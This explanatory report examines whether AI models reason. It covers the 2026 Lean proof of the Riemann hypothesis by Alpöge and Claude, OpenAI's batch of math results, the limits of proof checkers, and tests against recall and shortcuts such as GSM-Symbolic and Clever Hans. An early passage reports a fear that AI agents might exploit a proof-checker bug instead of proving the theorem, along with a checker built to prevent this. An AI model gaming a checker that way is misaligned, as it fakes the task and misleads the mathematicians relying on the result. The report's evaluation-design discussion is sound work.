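1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

To show how a formal statement can differ from the intended theorem, Buzzard writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI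 had never said that it did.

A machine check of the code also doesn't verify an accompanying paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on a result about fluid flow that OpenAI had announced in September. They showed that the result's Lean proof did not correspond to its written proof.

Kernel bugs are a smaller worry, because people can run several independently written checkers on the same proof. Joachim Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that some people feared AI agents would exploit a bug instead of writing the proof they were asked for. He had never seen an agent try this unless told to, but he built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability.

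### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a simple version of it in a blog post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Suppose each whole number x above 1 were prime with probability 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number expected under this rule by not much more than √n. Up to a million, the rule gives about 78,627 primes, and the actual number is 78,498. The difference is 129, well below the square root of a million, 1,000. Checking values of n one at a time could never prove the hypothesis, because the hypothesis covers every n.

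*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) notes that Levent Alpöge made his proof with an internal AI model. Alpöge released it on 20 November as 175,187 files of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the 17 million lines of code and found no explanatory comments. The files end in five theorems, of which one is the Riemann hypothesis and the others extend it to functions that govern primes in regular sequences, such as the primes that end in 7.

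A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They answered all four of Buzzard's questions. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, before Alpöge used it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of these checkers took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

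### Who supplied the ideas?

Alpöge published a four-page note with the code. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes him recalling that as a student he planned to work on the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work, in which he had the idea of combining two methods that appeared together in a simplified "toy" problem and guided Claude to the right setting for doing so. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

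He gives one example of what impressed him. The proof is based on an argument by Stepanov, which proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's method bounds the number of points on a curve by building a polynomial that vanishes many times at each point. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at each of N points, then N is at most d/m. Vanishing many times has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand operations in a row for primes up to a million.

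Alpöge says this line will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" In Stepanov's setting, the number of repeats is roughly the square root of the size of the number system, so Claude may have applied a known pattern in a new setting. The suggestion would then be less original, but it would still be a piece of reasoning.

The note is weak evidence about the process in some respects, because Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude and chose this example from what he says were tens of such moments. But Maier also reports Alpöge's admission that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, which is more informative than the praise. He could hardly have supplied the parts he doesn't understand. His guidance may have been essential to the overall strategy, but it is a poor explanation for much of what came after.

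### What the checker can and cannot explain

Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and its writer gets each one right with probability 0.9. If the writer can't correct mistakes, the whole proof is right with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁶. If a checker tests each step as soon as it is written and the writer can try again, each step takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, and the whole proof takes about 1,111. Even a writer who is right only once in a hundred attempts would finish after about 100,000 attempts, which is few for a computer. So the length of a proof rules out luck only if the writer couldn't check and retry each step in this way.

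This calculation overstates what a checker can do, because it assumes that every step is either right or wrong. Lean tests whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" is valid but doesn't help prove the Riemann hypothesis. If ten valid steps are available at each of a thousand stages, and only one of the ten leads towards the theorem, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ routes. Lean would accept every step along all of them, so something else has to choose which route to follow.

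Dividing the work into lemmas makes the choice easier. Once someone has stated a lemma, Lean can check whether a proof of it is complete, so a system can keep trying until it succeeds. Alpöge's files average about 21 lines for each theorem or lemma, which is short enough that generate and check could reasonably explain how a model might fill in many of the proofs. Generate and check explains much less about how anyone arrived at those 819,000 statements, because Lean accepts a true lemma whether or not it is useful.

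The checker helps even less with definitions. A definition isn't true or false, so the kernel can reject one that is badly formed but not one that is pointless. This is why Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's theorem passed. Mathematicians can tell that a definition is good only later, when it makes other results easier to prove.

A model can generate and check whole strategies too, but each trial is slow, because nobody finds out whether a strategy works until much of the proof is in place. The timeline in Alpöge's note runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. If testing one strategy took a day, a thousand copies of Claude could have tested about 41,000 in that time. A generator that finds a working strategy for a problem open since 1859 within 41,000 attempts already has very good judgement about which ones are promising. Alpöge supplied some of that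 judgement, but the checker doesn't explain where the rest came from.

#### Length is not originality

The length of a Lean proof is little evidence that it contains new ideas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that the 17 million lines exceed all the Lean code that people have ever written. But in September, an Anthropic model wrote about 13 million lines that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that they follow a 1995 exposition of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. The main ideas came from people, although Lean accepted the model's code. Filling the gaps in a written proof takes a different skill from finding the proof.

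The Riemann proof was also much longer than necessary. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same five theorems that is about 76,000 lines long. The original is more than 200 times as long.

Recall explains the Riemann proof less well than the Fermat proof, because there was no accepted proof to remember. It still explains many of the ingredients well. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Memory can account for knowing all of that, but not for choosing the relevant parts and fitting them together, unless somebody had already combined them in the same way.

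### What Mossel asks developers to disclose

Elchanan Mossel holds that claims of reasoning in language models are not yet refutable. He bases this view on the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) sets out what developers would have to disclose for their claims to meet this standard.

Mossel demands, among other things, training data that outsiders can search for earlier versions of a finding. Even then, they might miss an old idea that appeared in another language or in different words. For the Riemann hypothesis, outsiders would search for the ideas behind the proof, such as the chain of √X theta lifts, rather than for the proof itself.

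Mossel also wants experiments that other people can repeat. Developers update most major models continually, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment, and outsiders can't run experiments on an internal model at all. A company could meet this demand by keeping a frozen copy of the model and letting independent researchers use it.

Another demand is for the full transcript of the prompts and the model's answers, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of a discovery came from the prompts. Mossel adds that one conversation may not be enough, because many products carry summaries from one chat to the next. Full transcripts are especially important in the case of Alpöge, an expert who worked with Claude over many exchanges. Torres notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted his months of repeated work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

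Mossel also asks what the same researchers could have achieved with the same resources but without the AI. That comparison measures how useful the model is. Removing the researchers instead would be more informative about whether the model reasons. The October results come close to this test, since OpenAI says that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Another comparison would replace the model with an ordinary search program. DeepMind's AlphaTensor became famous in 2022 for discovering new ways to multiply matrices, but Mossel points out that Kauers and Moosbauer later found some of them by standard search.

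The remaining demand is that developers report failures alongside successes. Mossel's proposal does not fully address the complaint that motivated it. The paper says developers should publish four things: the training code, the searchable data, the model's architecture and parameters, and the transcript that led to the discovery. A company could publish all four without disclosing that the model had made no progress on a thousand other problems.

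Mossel is right that these gaps make claims about reasoning harder to test, but they don't make testing impossible. If a mathematician found Claude's main idea in an old paper, or if a frozen copy of the model failed at every comparable problem, the case that Claude reasoned would be weaker.

### Marcus and the October results

Gary Marcus made similar complaints in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), published the day after OpenAI released its results. He objected that OpenAI had described its method only as the "same procedure" with an unreleased model. Outsiders did not know the architecture, the training or the failure rate, or whether the model wrote each proof in one go before sending it to Lean or revised it in response to errors. Marcus concluded that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with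 no generality whatsoever" outside fields where a computer can check the answers.

A model could also have a procedure that works on new problems throughout mathematics but nowhere else. Such a procedure would fall short of general intelligence, yet it would still be reasoning in the working sense. Marcus's question about generality is important, but a negative answer wouldn't show that the model had merely retrieved its proofs.

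*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and counted 372 results, a rate of about 9 per cent. By OpenAI's count, 63 per cent of these were full solutions and another 27 per cent solved special cases. Only 78 were counterexamples, as the Jacobian and unit distance results were, so the model's success didn't depend on that kind of problem.

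Leech and colleagues also estimate how much computation the model used, which limits how much searching it can have done. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary computing time, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. If a serious attempt at a proof takes 20,000 tokens, 20 million tokens allow at most 1,000 attempts. Blind search couldn't succeed so often with so few attempts. But OpenAI published prompts for only ten results, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts, so outsiders can't see how the model used its tokens on the rest.

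Mathematicians have their own reasons to ask for some of this information. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) says that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known, and faults OpenAI for omitting proper attribution. Following this old custom would provide some of what Mossel wants, because it would separate the borrowed parts of a proof from the parts that still need an explanation.

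### Parrots and empty triumphs

The title of Aaronson's post about the Riemann proof uses "stochastic parrots" as a joke at the critics' expense. Some readers took it literally and attacked him for belittling language models, so he added a note explaining the irony. The implied argument is that something that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can't just be stitching words together at random. This argument works against anyone who used the phrase to predict that language models would fail at serious mathematics, but not against Bender or Mitchell, who made no such prediction when they clarified the phrase.

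Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede take a much less favourable view of the same results. In *After Math* (2026), they distinguish a logical proof, which is a valid chain of deductions that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. The two used to come together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and they argue that such a proof is an answer rather than a solution. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they apply this argument to Alpöge's proof.

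Aaronson agrees with part of this. He writes that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he expects to take years. Tao ranked three results announced on 20 November by how well people had "digested" them and put the Riemann proof last. Michael Rubinstein has started a readable guide, but his 265-page draft rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Nesterov gives a reason to think people may settle for less understanding. People already use chess programs whose strategies nobody can explain, and they treat a program as something that runs rather than something to understand.

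De Toffoli and Duede's thesis is about what readers get from a proof, and it can be true whether or not the model reasoned. A student can copy out Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes without doing any reasoning, and readers will still find the proof fully intelligible. A mathematician who works for years but leaves only notes in a private code has reasoned, even though readers get nothing from the notes. The Riemann proof could likewise be an empty triumph for mathematics and still be the product of reasoning.

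De Toffoli and Duede's historical point does bear on the process, though. If a person had written Alpöge's files, everyone would infer that the person grasped the main ideas, because there used to be no other way to produce such files. They think AI has made that inference unreliable, and the use of checkers gives some reason to agree. But if mathematicians find that the whole proof is built on a few reusable ideas, checker-driven search without judgement will become a less plausible explanation, since such a search would not favour ideas that people can reuse.

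### Which disclosures would change the odds most?

Luck and recall of a finished proof are already very improbable explanations for the Riemann proof, so the most valuable disclosures would test the other explanations. Suppose that two equally plausible rivals to reasoning remain: Alpöge supplied the decisive ideas, or the checker made up for a model that had little judgement. Suppose also that the proof was as likely to appear under the first rival as under reasoning, but only a hundredth as likely under the second. The average probability of the proof under the two rivals is then about half its probability under reasoning, so the likelihood ratio in favour of reasoning is only about 2.

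Suppose Anthropic published the complete transcript, and it showed Claude proposing the main ideas before Alpöge mentioned them. If such a transcript were a hundred times less likely when Alpöge supplied the ideas, and equally likely under every other explanation, the likelihood ratio would rise to about 100. Being able to search the training data would change the ratio much less here, because neither remaining rival explanation relies on recall. It would matter more if the transcript showed Claude stating a surprising idea without any steps leading up to it, because someone could then search the data for the idea's source.

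The priorities are different for OpenAI's October results, because a single prompt leaves little room for human help and a rough failure rate is already public. The most useful records for outsiders would be the complete attempts, including those on the more than 3,600 problems without a result, because they could show whether the model used its failures to choose what to try next. A frozen copy of the model would be even more useful, because independent mathematicians could give it problems they had written themselves.

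## Can tests separate reasoning from recall and shortcuts?

Outsiders rarely learn how a company's model found a proof, but they can test a model with their own questions. If they choose the questions well, a model that reasons will answer differently from one that recalls the answer or takes a shortcut. Psychologists learned to design such tests on infants and animals, including, early on, the famous horse Clever Hans, because these subjects can't report how they reach an answer.

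### Clever Hans

In 1904, visitors to a courtyard in Berlin watched a horse called Hans answer questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to add, read, tell the time and recognise playing cards. Some people suspected that his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was signalling to him, but Hans also answered correctly when von Osten was absent.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out in 1907 what Hans was doing. In *Clever Hans*, he describes asking the same kinds of question when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. To test reading, he showed Hans a card with a number that no person could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst also put large blinders on Hans and compared the horse's answers when he could see the questioner with his answers when he could only hear the questioner.

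| Test | With the possible source of help | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number (questioner knows it or not) | 98% of 42 right | 8% of 49 right |
| Adding two numbers (questioner knows the sum or not) | 29 of 31 right | 3 of 31 right |
| Questions in blinders (Hans sees the questioner or not) | 89% of 56 right | 6% of 35 right |

Hans needed to see somebody who knew the answer. Pfungst found out why by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, and Hans started tapping. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten didn't know he was doing this.

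The result depended on careful controls. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain his failures. The blinders also had to be large enough to block his view. In 39 of 108 earlier tests with smaller ones, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peeped round the edge, and Hans was right in 72 per cent of those 39. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans could not see. By that count, Hans was right about 53 per cent of the time with his view blocked, which would have suggested that he didn't need to see anyone to answer.

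Von Osten's theory was that Hans could hear people silently saying the question to themselves. He tested it with ear-muffs, and his results fitted the theory almost perfectly. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly with his ears covered, and did just as well when Pfungst didn't think the question at all. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion.

### Changing what a rival explanation depends on

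Pfungst changed something that mattered only to a rival explanation and kept the task the same. Reading an 8 on a card is equally hard whether or not the questioner has seen the card. If Hans could read, his success rate should have stayed about the same when the questioner hadn't seen it, and if he relied on the questioner, it should have fallen to chance. Both explanations predicted success at every public performance, so more performances could not have distinguished them. The controlled tests could, because a horse that normally got 29 sums in 31 right would have only about two chances in 10³⁰ of getting three or fewer right out of 31.

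Researchers can test language models in the same way. Recall works only if a question resembles something in the training data, so researchers can change the wording or the numbers. A shortcut depends on a telltale feature, so they can remove the feature or make it point to the wrong answer, as Niven and Kao did with BERT. Human help often comes as hints in the prompt, which researchers can leave out.

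Researchers can also remove the task and keep the telltale feature. In one story from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2011 test of common sense, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" either removed or repaired. A reader who knows about trees and roofs can tell which one "it" is. But people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so word statistics alone favour the right answer. Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes how Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave a language model called RoBERTa altered sentences that no longer made sense. The model still chose the "right" answer at least 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. It had scored above 80 per cent on some runs of the real test, so the clues explained part of its margin over guessing, but perhaps only a third.

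Recall is hard to rule out. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data contained parts of two widely used tests, BIG-bench and DROP. Deleting exact copies would not solve the problem, because a model might piece an answer together from similar questions. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval.

One way to test for reasoning rather than recall is to change a rule that nearly all the training data follows. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the same sum is 100, because each column adds up to nine and carries one. Ananya reports that GPT-4 did better than chance on sums like this but far worse than in base 10. A model that only remembered sums should have failed almost completely, while one with a fully general method should have done about equally well in both bases. The result suggests that GPT-4 had a method that only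 partly carried over to base 9.

Nouha Dziri's team at the Allen Institute for AI got a clearer result with GPT-3. They trained the model further on almost all multiplication problems up to four digits by two, with worked solutions for many of them, and kept back a fifth for testing. It became almost perfect on the problems it had seen but did poorly on those it had not seen. The team also found that models sometimes wrote completely wrong calculations that ended in the right answer. GPT-3 had apparently memorized products instead of learning to multiply.

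Small changes in wording can also help test whether a model is reasoning. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish tasks that a model plainly fails from tasks on which it does well until an unimportant detail changes. Erik Arakelyan's team tested for the second kind of failure. They asked six models whether one sentence implied another, then rephrased the second sentence without changing its meaning. For example, "Sweat built up upon his face" became "The sweat had built up on his face". On sentences from outside the training data, models changed up to 58 per cent of their decisions. But the team used only sentences that the models had first classified correctly, so every changed decision was an error. A fairer measure would also count wrong answers that became right.

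### Mitchell's six principles

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that AI researchers should borrow their methods from people who study animals and babies. (She is not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper.) She set out six principles in a 2025 lecture, which she turned into an essay, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, and in 2026 Mitchell published them in the journal AI Magazine. In her view, researchers should:

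1. be aware of their own tendency to see human traits in whatever they test;
2. doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and run control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour;
3. vary the questions to find out whether success is robust and general;
4. be curious about the mechanism behind a score;
5. distinguish performance from competence, since a system may have an ability that the test prevents it from showing;
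6. analyse failures, and publish negative results.

Mitchell illustrates the first principle by warning that a monkey that appears to be smiling is terrified. She considers the second principle perhaps the most important and the one that AI researchers most often ignore. Her examples for it are Hans and a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up, or a square pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others.

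Five years later, a team led by Scarf noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top, but never bounced in the scenes with the square. When they moved the bounce to the scenes with the square, the infants preferred the square. When the circle bounced in both scenes, the infants chose each shape about half the time. The original study's lead author replied in 2015 that subtle differences in Scarf's scenes might have hidden what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the experiment and found no significant preference for the helper. By then, this one question about babies had gone through 17 years and several rounds of criticism, and Mitchell says such exchanges are rare in AI research.

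Mitchell and Martha Lewis applied the third principle to a 2023 claim that GPT-3 matched or beat people at analogies. In one type of question, abc changes to abd, and the task is to change pqrs in the same way (the usual answer is pqrt). Mitchell and Lewis invented alphabets in which some letters had swapped places or symbols had replaced the letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. The models' drop is stronger evidence than a low score alone, because the people's results show that the new questions were not just harder.

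For the fourth principle, Mitchell's group used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. They asked people and reasoning models for the new grid and the rule behind it. When people produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models. The models received each colour as a number, and some of their rules relied on the size of those numbers, which were only labels. Counting only right grids would therefore have given the models too much credit. Researchers could test for this reliance on labels by renumbering the colours, which would leave the puzzle the same but break any rule that depended on the numbers. That would be better evidence than the stated rules, because a model might invent a rule after producing the grid.

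Errors can also reveal how a model works. *Embers of Autoregression*, which Mitchell cites for the sixth principle, found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even on otherwise equivalent tasks. A general procedure would not produce this pattern by itself, but training to predict text might well produce it.

Mitchell says in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. Two Apple studies show how easily a reasonable test can produce a disputed conclusion.

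### New numbers in school problems

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems that developers have often used to compare models. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They gave all 5,000 questions to 25 models, most of them small by today's standards. They defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, which is close to the working definition in this report.

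If a model reasons in this sense, new names and numbers should make little difference to its score. But scores varied from one set of 100 questions to another, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range, which Mirzadeh and colleagues thought might be due to contamination. GPT-4o scored almost the same on the original and altered questions.

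They also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A further price cut to $0.30 after 25 minutes lowers the total to $24, and a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. Accuracy fell as the researchers added clauses, and it fell faster with each addition.

Accuracy fell most, by up to 65 per cent, when questions included clauses that did not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning.

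The three results need separate interpretations. Changing the numbers in a question usually changes the answer, so a model that had memorized the old answers should have failed nearly every time, much as Hans did. The models did not fail anywhere near that often. This result is good evidence against the simplest form of recall, although the paper is famous as evidence against reasoning. The models may still have memorized patterns of solution and filled in the new numbers. The irrelevant clauses are a better test of that, because they make a question look as if it calls for subtraction without changing the correct calculation.

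#### The dispute over the statistics

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with new names and numbers on 20 of the same models. They used a statistical method that accounts for how a hard question tends to be hard in all its versions. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant drop. They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. After they accounted for the larger numbers, four of the eight drops were no longer significant.

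The larger numbers also weaken the figure in the original study that looks most convincing. If each model's score were equally likely to land on the low or high side, 21 or more out of 25 would land on the high side only about once in 2,200 tries. But the models all took the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to involve easier sums, they would have raised every model's score, so the 21 results are not independent pieces of evidence.

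A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving each question, its score on a set of 100 would typically vary by about four points by luck, so a test with 100 original questions can easily miss a small drop. The re-evaluation weakens the evidence for a general failure, but it doesn't show that all 12 of the other models were unaffected.

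Długosz and colleagues then looked for causes in the eight models that did get worse. Microsoft's phi-2 showed no drop when it wrote a short program to do the sums, which suggests that its trouble was with arithmetic. The smallest Google model recovered when the examples in its prompt listed the known quantities under a heading, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Only two models had drops for which the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. Their study covered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and did not include the irrelevant clauses.

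#### Were the kiwis a trick question?

Another objection to the irrelevant clauses is that school problems seldom mention a fact for no reason, so a sensible solver might conclude that the small kiwis are not supposed to count. This explains much of the drop in scores. By March 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most about two percentage points, which could be chance, on problems where the extra clause clearly had no bearing on the answer. One such clause offered a discount on orders larger than the one in the question. When the added clauses included ambiguous ones, scores fell about as much as they had in 2024. Only 117 problems had clearly irrelevant clauses, so the test could have missed a small effect.

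Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the errors of the weakest models of 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight solved problems in which a similar remark did not affect the answer, then gave them a new problem. A person would probably have learned from the examples to ignore the remark. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. These small models do seem to have been turning phrases into operations, but the result is little evidence about the stronger ones.

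### Puzzles of increasing size

The second Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), varied the length of a problem instead of its wording. It used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules and the method are the same for three disks as for twenty. A model that has learned the method should be able to keep using it as disks are added, whereas one that has memorized solutions should fail at sizes it has not seen.

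Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that don't write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds' accuracy fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models only delay the collapse and "ultimately encounter the same fundamental limitations".

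*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply published the same month, argues that the tests confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Its human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply objects that the scoring ignored limits on how much a model can write, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. It also points out that a long solution is not necessarily difficult.

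Simple arithmetic illustrates the first objection. A tower of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. If each move took ten tokens to write, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens could finish a tower of twelve disks but not thirteen, however well it knew the method. Occasional errors have a similar effect. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 would complete ten disks without error about 36 per cent of the time, and fifteen disks practically never. So we would expect accuracy to collapse to zero both in a model with no general method and in one with a good method and a small error rate.

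These explanations don't account for every failure. Another puzzle in the study, swapping ten red checkers with ten blue ones along a row, takes only 120 moves, far too few to reach an output limit. The reply suggests accepting solutions in other forms, such as a program that prints the moves, but a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise that a model could easily have memorized. A better test would change the rules in a way no textbook covers, ask for a program, and run the program on puzzles of several sizes.

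Including impossible puzzles in a test is a mistake, because a model that correctly reports that there is no solution gets no credit. The claim about fundamental limitations has also become less plausible. Language models have since helped to write proofs with a great many interdependent steps, although those models had checkers to catch their errors and the models in the puzzle study did not.

### How reliable are current models on easy questions?

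*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a test from a team at Google, made up of questions that people find easy. It has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four close variants of one task. One task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a photograph of a neon sign. Another is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

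Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then gave credit only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and the variants in a group. By this stricter measure, the five averaged 85.8 per cent, with the best at 92.4 and the worst at 80.5.

Some of this fall is arithmetic. If a model has a 97 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, it will get all of four independent questions right only about 89 per cent of the time. An error rate of a few per cent is therefore enough to explain a fall to 86 per cent. If these models had been relying on the exact wording of familiar questions, their scores should have fallen much further on the variants.

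Weaker models were far less consistent. One answered at least one question correctly in nearly every group but was consistent in fewer than one group in five. Which figure matters depends on how people use the model. Someone with a proof checker can discard the failures and needs only one success, but someone who asks a single question and acts on the answer relies on the model being consistent.

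In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. Models also had consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably and that models cannot answer from the text alone. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial puzzles, the most common error was misreading the picture, followed by choosing a wrong approach. Most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are therefore poor evidence about reasoning, because a model that miscounts the mugs may still reason correctly from the wrong number.

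Kelly and colleagues took their question categories from failures that people had shared on social media. They built each group of questions from one that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they required that a failure look absurd. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the questions are not a fair sample of easy ones, so the scores don't show how often a model fails at ordinary tasks. The selection also makes the 96 to 98 per cent more impressive. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* uses its title to describe such uneven abilities, and one of its examples is the kiwi problem, which stronger models now handle well when the wording is clear.

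### Designing a stronger test

A strong test starts with new problems, written after the model's training has ended. Researchers should keep most of them private, as Kelly and colleagues did by releasing only about a fifth of their questions. The problems should also differ in structure from familiar ones, because a model could solve an old problem with new numbers by following a memorized method.

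The researchers then need to write down what each rival explanation predicts. For a set of arithmetic problems with multiple-choice answers, the predictions might look like this:

| Explanation | Original question | New numbers | Irrelevant clause added | Answer choices without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the answer | High | Near or below guessing | Uncertain | High if the choices are familiar |
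| Recall of a solution pattern | High | High | Low | Guessing |
| Shortcut in the choices | High | High if the clue remains | High | High |
| General procedure | High | High | High | Guessing |

Only the whole row of results, not any single column, distinguishes the general procedure from its rivals. If a model scores high in the first three columns and no better than guessing in the last, each rival explanation has made at least one wrong prediction. Those wrong predictions give the test the high likelihood ratio that extraordinary evidence requires.

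It also matters when the researchers choose the variants. Suppose a model reasons soundly but has a 5 per cent chance of failing any variant through bad luck. Someone who tries 20 variants has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, and can publish it as proof that the model does not reason. A developer can instead publish only the variants that the model passed. Fixing the variants and the scoring in advance prevents both.

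People should take the same tests as the models. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that nobody would expect such variation from a school pupil who understood mathematics, but they tested only models, 25 of them. Pupils might also do worse with larger numbers or misread the remark about kiwis. *StateSight* gave 60 of its puzzles to 30 adults and marked their answers by the same rules as the models' answers. It could then separate puzzles that were hard only for the models from those that were hard for people too. The adults' answers can also show whether a question makes sense, although 30 volunteers can't represent people in general.

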